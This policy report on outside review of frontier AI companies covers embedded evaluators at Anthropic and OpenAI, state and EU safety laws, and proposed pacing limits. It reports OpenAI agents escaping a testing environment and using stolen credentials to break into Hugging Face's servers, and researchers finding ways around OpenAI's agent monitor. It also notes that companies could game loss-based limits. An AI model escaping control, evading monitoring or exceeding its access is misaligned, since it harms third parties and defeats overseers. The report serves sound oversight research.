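Rival companies, government institutes, campaign groups and specialist nonprofits have all checked AI companies' safety work, and since autumn 2026 some of the specialists have worked inside the companies. None of them can stop a release. California and the European Union can now penalise companies for breaking some safety promises, and New York will be able to from January 2027, but companies still write most of those promises themselves.

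The table includes the AI Safety Index, a report card from the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group.

| Reviewer | Who chooses it | Who pays | What it sees | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival company (2025 exchange) | The two companies | Each pays for its own tests | Released models, with some safeguards relaxed | Its results |
| Government institutes | Governments, with the company's consent | Taxpayers | Often early versions of a model | What it agrees with the company |
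| AI Safety Index | The Future of Life Institute | Donors | Public documents and survey answers | Anything |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | About as much as Anthropic's own risk staff | Its findings, minus redactions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | Terms differ | Selected models, tests and records | Findings, minus redactions |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Each company | Probably each company | Not yet settled | No stated duty to publish |

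### When rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, and they published the results in August. Each company relaxed some of its usual safeguards so that the other could test the underlying model.

In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4, according to VentureBeat, though two other OpenAI models were more willing to help with simulated misuse. Anthropic noted that comparing results is useful because these tests put a model in long, invented situations, and no single team can try all the possible designs.

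The exchange came too late to serve as a check on releases, though, because both companies were already selling the models. It also depended on goodwill between competitors. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service, but kept access open for safety tests.

### Government testers and outside raters

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models by agreement with the companies. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported that it had worked with both institutes and with private testers such as METR and Apollo Research. Outside testers of o3 received early versions and versions OpenAI was considering for launch. OpenAI includes their findings in its own reports "where possible and relevant", so it decides which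 findings to include.

The institutes are publicly funded, so they don't need a company's fees, but they still need its permission to test its models. In June 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that President Trump's executive order on AI should go further and require testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

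The Future of Life Institute publishes the AI Safety Index without needing anyone's permission. It picks a panel of experts, who grade each company on public documents and its answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition, the best overall grade was a C+, for Anthropic and OpenAI, and no company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses humans. The graders can be as blunt as they like, but they have the least access of any reviewer in the table. The institute also campaigns for tighter limits on AI, so companies can dismiss a bad grade as political.

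A METR pilot in early 2026 combined the index's main advantage, comparison, with much better access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. METR was assessing the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes. METR reported that, apart from cases noted in the text, no company had redacted anything important to its conclusions. The pilot is the closest thing so far to expert review of several companies in a single round.

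Access before release matters because some dangers appear long before a model is finished. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final model couldn't have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on how well a company monitors its models, which a tester can't learn from the model alone.

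### METR inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees what it calls employee-like access. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes the terms:

- METR's staff get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams.
- Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.
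- METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them.
- Anthropic can require redactions in categories set beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how it designs its models.
- METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic compares this with the examiners that regulators place in large banks. But a bank can't choose its examiner or end the arrangement. The regulator can also fine the bank, while METR can apply pressure only through publicity.

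Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says reviewers should be experts in testing advanced models, hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. METR seems to meet the last condition, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

Accenture's position is less clear. The consulting firm will also put evaluators inside Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture sells services built on Claude, so a damaging finding could hurt its own business. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see.

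### What the published reviews found

METR had already conducted outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic's policy requires such reviews only in some circumstances. When the company introduced its regular Risk Reports in February 2026, it said its models didn't yet require one, but it commissioned reviews anyway as trials. When the policy does require a review, the reviewers must see a full or nearly full version of the report, have no major conflicts of interest and publish their assessment.

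By November 2026 METR had published five reviews of these reports and their forerunners. The most critical came in May. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, partly on the basis of a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) objected that:

- the survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse
- Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no"
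- the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could replace researchers.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests. If it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version in response. Review is supposed to find problems like these, which a reader would have missed by checking only whether Anthropic had published its report on time.

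Redactions have become more of a problem as the reviews have moved closer to commercial secrets. In March 2026, METR (2026) counted five redactions in a report on Claude Opus 4.6 and thought that publishing the redacted text would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much. By contrast, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

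According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks for that assessment. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but it was very uncertain and wouldn't have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. The estimate also depends on the method of calculation. Anthropic's scores on a broad set of tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Much of the evidence that could help readers decide which number to believe is missing.

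In late November, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company couldn't give the committee the full report, because the redacted information could help other AI developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

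The worry about secrets is fair. Hackers stole one of METR's access keys earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But American nuclear operators keep their inspection reports from the public and still show them to their insurer. Nobody in a position similar to that insurer's can read METR's full report.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic by giving outside evaluators employee-level access. Ten days later the company announced that outsiders could assess its models during training. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company named no partners and gave no terms. OpenAI named four partners in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

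| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run using trial and error, and later its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
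| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with a larger assessment planned for 2027 |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* has the most detailed terms. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions of confidential information. Transluce isn't accepting payment. It will study at least one model that only OpenAI's employees use, but it can't publish any results about such models. Outsiders know least about these models, which are also the most likely to cause trouble before release.

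The agreement does have some protections. Transluce will publish a list of the access it asked for and didn't get. It can also take disagreements with OpenAI about redactions to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body on the board of OpenAI's parent foundation. The committee has some power over the company and will receive the full report even if the public version is redacted.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise treats an evaluator's right to explain the limits of its evaluation as essential. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, such as from records.

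Transluce notes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but is glad about the programme, because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. Mowshowitz is more doubtful about Goodfire, whose job looks a lot like contract work.

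Narrow access can still produce results. Earlier in 2026, two researchers, from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent three weeks looking for ways around the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several, and also found that when the testing began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors every such run for its most capable models, according to its October 2026 post *How we detect frontier model misalignment*. In the climate and human rights records, a specific criticism is rarely followed by a specific change. It probably helped that OpenAI wanted the fix anyway, because its agents had just broken into another firm's servers.

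Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) aims to make it harder for companies to ignore what evaluators find. The company makes a specific safety claim, such as that training didn't reward a model for undermining its controls, and the evaluator tries to confirm or refute it. The company then has to defend or withdraw the claim. But Apollo accepts that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

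### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Inside evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the company and the researchers disagree about why.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details.

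Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers maintain in their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

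The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company has to be able to punish real leaks, and a researcher can break a rule with good intentions. But whichever account is true, employees who don't know what they're allowed to share will probably tell evaluators less. The three researchers said they feared that how OpenAI had talked about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement.

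Formal protections don't clearly cover employees who talk to METR, which is a private nonprofit. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* forbids retaliation and recognises employees' right to report to government agencies, and California law protects certain safety staff who warn the authorities or their own managers about catastrophic risks. A written rule on what employees may tell an evaluator, agreed before the evaluator arrives, would protect both the staff and the company's secrets.

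### The auditors due by the end of December

Under the White House accord, six companies have until 31 December to hire an outside auditor or evaluator. The deadline may require little new from Anthropic or OpenAI, since both have linked their existing evaluators to the accord. It is not yet settled what the auditors must check, or whether a specialist nonprofit and a large consulting firm would count equally.

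The choice of what auditors check matters. The chemical industry's auditors certified procedures, and this had no clear effect on pollution or accidents. An auditor who confirmed only that OpenAI had a monitoring team would have missed its unmonitored training runs.

### How three laws back the companies' promises

Reviewers can report that a company has broken a commitment, but only a government can penalize the company, and the first laws that allow such penalties are recent.

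| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Main document | A public safety framework | A public safety framework | A framework for the EU's AI Office, with a public summary if needed |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
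| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator | European Commission |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, protects model weights and uses outside evaluators. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

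A company breaks the law if it fails to publish these documents, report an incident or follow its own framework, or if it makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Even for the smallest company under these duties, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the embarrassment of losing in court would probably hurt more than the fine.

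The law's definition of an incident is narrow. A model that escapes its developer's control counts if it kills or injures someone. If nobody gets hurt, the company usually has to report only actual catastrophic harm or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law. The main differences are that New York's law sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, has a higher penalty for repeat violations, and creates an office that will assess the large developers and publish yearly reports. The office could become a regular public reviewer, which California lacks.

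**The European Union.** The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign it write a framework, give the AI Office a report on each model before selling it in Europe, and normally use independent outside evaluators. They don't need outside evaluators if, for example, the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign still have to meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

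The European penalties are much larger. A company with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €300 million. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model, order safeguards and ultimately restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

### Can a company comply by promising less?

In California, a company can mostly avoid a breach by weakening its promise first. Suppose its framework promises an outside test before every major release. Skipping the test would break the law. But the company can first change the promise to a test "where practical", publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, and then skip the test legally. The law requires the company to have an approach to each subject the law lists, but doesn't set how strict that approach must be.

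This adds a legal penalty to the ratchet effect, because a company that promises more gives the attorney general more to sue over. The duty to justify a change offers some protection, since critics can quote the justification. But having to explain itself in public didn't stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

EU law leaves less room for this. Companies must assess and reduce risks whatever their frameworks promise, and the Commission can judge whether their measures are adequate. It is not yet clear whether it will, because it has been able to fine these companies only since August.

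Companies can also keep their legal promises separate from their voluntary ones. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet "baseline legal requirements" and has designated it as its framework under the California law. The company's older Preparedness Framework is a separate document. Anthropic likewise has a compliance framework for California alongside its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy.

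There is a reasonable case for having two documents, because a company can be ambitious in the voluntary one, and admit when it falls short, without handing evidence to a prosecutor. But this separation also means that the best-known promises may have the least legal force. Anthropic's promise to pause, for example, was in the voluntary policy. Breaking a promise there could still cause legal trouble if the company had misled people about it, but it wouldn't automatically violate the framework that the law requires.

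An early dispute shows how hard it can be to establish a breach. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the California law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that OpenAI had rated "High" for hacking ability. The group read OpenAI's framework as requiring extra safeguards for such a model, in case it acted against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which OpenAI didn't think this one could.

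OpenAI had drafted the wording. A company that drafts its own rule can leave it vague, perhaps by accident, and then offer the most convenient reading when someone complains. The Midas Project couldn't take the question to court because only the attorney general can enforce that part of the law.

### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei wants Congress to replace some of these self-written promises with common rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, his November 2026 essay, he proposes that a law for the leading developers should include:

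- compulsory assessments of the risks from their models
- compulsory testing by outsiders
- evaluators inside the companies
- government power to block training that is too risky
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

He opposes a general pause. The proposal would fix several weaknesses in the present arrangements, since companies could no longer decide whether to let a reviewer in, and someone could act on a bad result before a model exists. It would also protect a careful company from falling behind rivals that skip the same steps. Common rules of this kind worked much better than self-set pledges in the laboratory games. Deciding when training is too risky would be hard. METR and Anthropic couldn't quite agree on whether Anthropic's July models had crossed an early warning threshold, even with the same data.

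David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture means that companies shape regulation to serve themselves, for instance by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The suspicion has some basis. Anthropic already has evaluators in its offices and expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation with Accenture, so a law requiring inside evaluators would demand less extra work from it than from a newcomer. A company that helps write the tests may also find them easier to pass.

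But a waiting period and a power to block training would mainly restrict the leading companies, including Anthropic, and give others time to catch up. Inside evaluators are more likely to keep newcomers out. Congress could reduce that problem by exempting smaller developers, as California does with its revenue limit. It could also reduce it by having a public body choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on the industry. That should appeal to critics who worry about capture, because companies would no longer choose their own reviewers.

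Another proposal for Congress is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a frontier safety bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan negotiated for months, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Obernolte had wanted a bill that would override state AI laws. If a federal law replaced those laws with weaker duties, companies could end up with fewer enforceable promises than they have now.

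LawAI's commentary also gives companies a reason to want a statute. Without one, the government may try to control advanced models through older powers that were not designed for the purpose, have a doubtful legal basis, and give the company no fair hearing.

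## What a review cycle for frontier AI would need

AI companies already publish safety frameworks, some allow outside review, and a few laws punish some kinds of broken promises. But nobody sets a date by which every company must report, compares the reports and asks for better pledges in the next round. Whoever organises such a cycle will have to settle several questions on which the climate, human rights and arms control systems differ.

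### How companies differ from countries

Climate and human rights reviews cover nearly 200 countries, but perhaps half a dozen companies matter most for frontier AI, so reviewers could examine each company much more closely. Governments can also compel companies to report, whereas nobody can compel a country like the United States to. A review system with that power has less need to attract members with easy terms, although no single government has full power over both American and Chinese companies.

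In other ways, companies are harder to review than countries. A country gives away little by reporting its emissions, but a detailed account of how a company trains its models could help a rival. Competing companies that agree to slow down may break competition law, which doesn't stop governments from signing treaties. Models also change within months. The Paris pledges and the UN human rights reviews run on cycles of about five years, which is longer than AI safety frameworks have existed.

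### A common template or free form?

The Seoul commitments let each company choose the form of its framework. This freedom makes joining easy, as it did before Paris, and lets a company concentrate on the risks from its own models, but it also makes companies hard to compare. The G7's Hiroshima process uses a common questionnaire instead. Wang and colleagues want future commitments to specify what evidence would count as success.

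A template could lead companies to work on whatever the form covers and neglect the rest, much as governments passed the laws that money-laundering inspectors looked for. A short compulsory section followed by a free-form one would probably work best. In the compulsory section, a company could list the models that only its own staff use, the planned tests it skipped, the safeguards it changed and anything that went wrong since its last report.

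### Peers, experts or both?

Engineers at rival companies are good at spotting weak tests because they run similar ones. But a company has the most to lose by showing its secrets to a rival, and two companies that review each other may be lenient with each other, as friendly governments are in the human rights reviews. Apollo Research and METR favour independent evaluators who work inside the companies. Few people have the skills for this, and so far each company picks its own evaluators.

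American nuclear inspectors combine both kinds of review by borrowing staff from other plants. Engineers from several AI companies could instead agree on how to run a test, and independent experts would then run it and see the confidential results.

### May a company weaken its pledge?

A strict progression rule would forbid companies from weakening their commitments. But some old rules should be dropped, such as Anthropic's three-month testing interval, which led to hurried tests. A strict rule also invites the ratchet effect, in which companies promise less because they can't back out later. If companies can change their commitments freely, however, they can drop a rule just before it would apply.

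California's law takes a middle course by requiring a company to publish its reasons within 30 days of a change. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) similarly promised that OpenAI would be transparent about "when, how, and why" its operating principles change. However, giving reasons puts little burden on a company.

Reasons for changing a commitment would do more good if companies gave them before the change took effect. For example, a company might have to give 60 days' notice, during which a reviewer would publish an opinion on the new wording. The company then couldn't loosen a rule in the same week that a model was about to break it. The notice requirement would need an exception for urgent corrections, since an outdated safeguard can also do harm.

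### Adding up the total risk

Risks that look acceptable at each company can be unacceptable together. Suppose, for illustration, that each of six companies has a 1% chance per year of having a dangerous model stolen. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one company has a model stolen in a given year is 1 − 0.99⁶, or nearly 6%. One stolen copy may be enough to cause a disaster, so the weakest company's security matters more than the average level of security.

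Nobody can calculate the real risks this precisely, and a single total would create false confidence. METR's pilot with four companies in early 2026 suggests a more modest stocktake, in which the same experts examine every company's most capable models and report where the safeguards are weakest. Every company would have to trust those experts with its secrets. If one company refused, the stocktake might miss the largest risk.

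### A calendar or a trigger?

With a fixed calendar, anyone can see when a report is late. Anthropic already publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. But a calendar that suits one year may be far too slow for the next. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's data on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A drop of 0.1 would take about four and a half years at the old rate, nearly a full five-year Paris cycle, but less than eight months at the new one.

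The other option is to review each important new model, as California and the European Union partly do, but this requires a definition of "important". California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic used less than that for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A trigger based only on computation could therefore miss some of the most capable models.

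Using both would be safer. Reviewers would examine a much stronger model before the company's own staff began to rely on it, and would visit at least every six months. METR's October assessment of research at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people working for eleven weeks. Two such assessments a year at each of six companies would take about 330 person-weeks a year, or roughly seven people working full time. Reviewing every major risk would take several times as many people.

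### What should follow a bad review?

Under the White House accord, bad findings go to the company's own board. Dario Amodei wants the government to be able to block risky training, while critics such as Alex Pascal want legal liability. Harsher consequences give a company more reason both to fix a problem and to hide it. A company that finds and reports a dangerous ability shouldn't end up worse off than one that never ran the test.

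One way to manage this is to increase the pressure in steps, as the nuclear inspectors do. The company and a regulator would receive the finding at the same time, and the company would have perhaps 30 days to fix the problem. After that, the reviewer would publish the finding, and the regulator could impose a fine or delay a release. The regulator would fine a company at once for concealing a problem. It would also need the power to act immediately if the danger were severe.

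### How much checking is enough?

A larger penalty can partly make up for weaker inspection, and vice versa. In a hypothetical example, two AI companies, A and B, are each considering a safeguard that costs $60 million. A disaster at either company would hurt both, so each safeguard saves each company $40 million in expected losses.

| Gain or loss, $ million | B adopts the safeguard | B skips it |
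|---|---|---|
| A adopts the safeguard | A: 20, B: 20 | A: −20, B: 40 |
| A skips it | A: 40, B: −20 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If both adopt it, for instance, A saves $80 million and spends $60 million.

Suppose first that both companies unilaterally pledge to adopt the safeguard. Each gains $20 million if both keep their pledges. But if B keeps its pledge, A can gain $40 million by breaking its own, and if B breaks its pledge, A avoids a $20 million loss by also breaking its own. Either way, A is $20 million better off skipping the safeguard.

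Now suppose A and B each promise to adopt the safeguard only if the other does, and nobody checks. This protects A from a rival that openly refuses, because A can skip the safeguard too and end up with nothing instead of losing $20 million, but it doesn't protect A from a rival that lies. If A adopts the safeguard, B gets $40 million by pretending to adopt it and only $20 million by keeping its word. A has the same incentive to pretend, so both will probably skip it.

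The final addition is an inspector who has probability p of catching a company that skips its safeguard. If caught, the company pays a fine of F million dollars, and its rival drops its own safeguard early enough that the company gains nothing from skipping.

- Keeping the pledge brings 20.
- Skipping brings 40 with probability 1 − p, and −F with probability p. The average is 40 − p(40 + F).
- Keeping the pledge therefore pays if p is greater than 20/(40 + F).

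If the pledges are unilateral, the rival keeps its safeguard whatever the inspector finds, so the fine is the only penalty and p has to be greater than 20/F.

| Fine | Detection needed, unilateral pledges | Detection needed, conditional pledges |
|---|---|---|
| None | Keeping never pays | More than 50% |
| $1 million | Keeping never pays | More than 49% |
| $60 million | More than 33% | More than 20% |
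| $160 million | More than 12.5% | More than 10% |

A fine of $1 million, California's maximum per violation, makes almost no difference here. The condition has a much larger effect, because losing the rival's safeguard is equivalent to a $40 million penalty, and no court has to impose it. But the rival's dropping its safeguard also harms the public, which is a good reason to prefer larger fines to retaliation.

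Inspectors also sometimes wrongly accuse honest companies. A wrongly accused company has paid for its own safeguard, loses the benefit of its rival's safeguard and pays the fine, F. If this happens with probability q, keeping the pledge brings an average of 20 − q(40 + F), and is more profitable than skipping the safeguard if (p − q)(40 + F) is greater than 20. With a $60 million fine and a 10% rate of false accusations, the detection rate has to exceed 30%, up from 20% without false accusations. At the same 10% rate, a fine above $160 million would make an honest company in this example better off refusing the deal.

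### Would competition law allow it?

Two companies that each promise to limit AI development if the other does may be making an illegal agreement not to compete. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming their paying subscribers.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they can slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubts that companies are sincere when they ask for both safety regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The two requests can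 be consistent, since either could stop a rival from gaining by skipping a safeguard, but an exemption would let the companies choose the terms themselves.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of competition experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance from the competition agencies. For example, a company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition.

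Another doubted that agencies are allowed to weigh safety against lost competition at all, and cited a 1978 Supreme Court case. In that case, a professional society of engineers had banned competitive bidding and argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous work, but the Court rejected the argument.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose structured safety talks instead. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller thinks companies can already do more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

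Most of a review cycle probably needs no exemption from competition law, because sharing test methods and incident reports restricts competition much less than agreeing to delay a model. If a government wants a delay, a law that requires one is legally safer than a private deal, because companies don't make an agreement with each other by obeying the same law.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

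In November 2026 OpenAI proposed common limits for all the leading companies. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Anthropic had already turned its strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, so both companies' approaches now depend heavily on what their rivals do.

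OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is about as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, and pretraining loss is its logarithm.

Perplexity also improves when a company finds more efficient ways to train, which a limit on computing power would miss. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that METR's Ajeya Cotra considers perplexity a natural basis for limits. Mowshowitz likes the measure too but notes that companies use different test texts and divide text into different units, so their scores aren't comparable. OpenAI tested its models on its own code, which rivals can't see. A common limit would need a common test that no company could train on.

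Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI didn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. The last two omissions leave p and F unspecified in the example above. OpenAI does recognise the temptation to cheat. It argues that careful companies need shared rules to avoid falling behind, and reports that pausing its most capable models in September had "a real competitive cost".

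### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but he sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

Loss misses much of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning to make a model better at science problems, coding and other tasks, and these improvements don't show up in the loss. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. The figures are from Faisal.

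| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through.

A limit on perplexity could still slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that open models with the same perplexity improve about half as fast as the best open models overall. If this also held for the leading companies, freezing perplexity would at most make a year's progress take nearly two years. Ivanov isn't sure this would hold, because companies under such a limit would put more effort into other kinds of improvement.

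Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily game the measure. The limit would make them want bad test scores instead of the good ones they normally want. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports his argument that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong.

In the two-company example, suppose an inspector catches 30% of cheats and the fine is $60 million. Skipping then brings in $10 million on average, compared with $20 million for keeping the pledge. If gaming cuts the detection rate to 15%, the average for skipping rises to $25 million, which is more than a company makes by keeping the pledge.

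The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: a finished model's overall abilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A company would find it harder to game all four measures than one. The last two are closer to the danger, though reviewers will probably disagree more about how to measure them. Kaplan wants outside auditors inside the companies to check the figures, which would supply the reviewer missing from OpenAI's proposal.

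In July, AI company employees called on the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Constantin puts the number of signatories at 1,134. Better tools for checking what a rival is training would matter most between countries such as the United States and China, because neither can fine the other's companies for work done at home. Without a fine, the companies in the example would need a better than 50% chance of catching each other.
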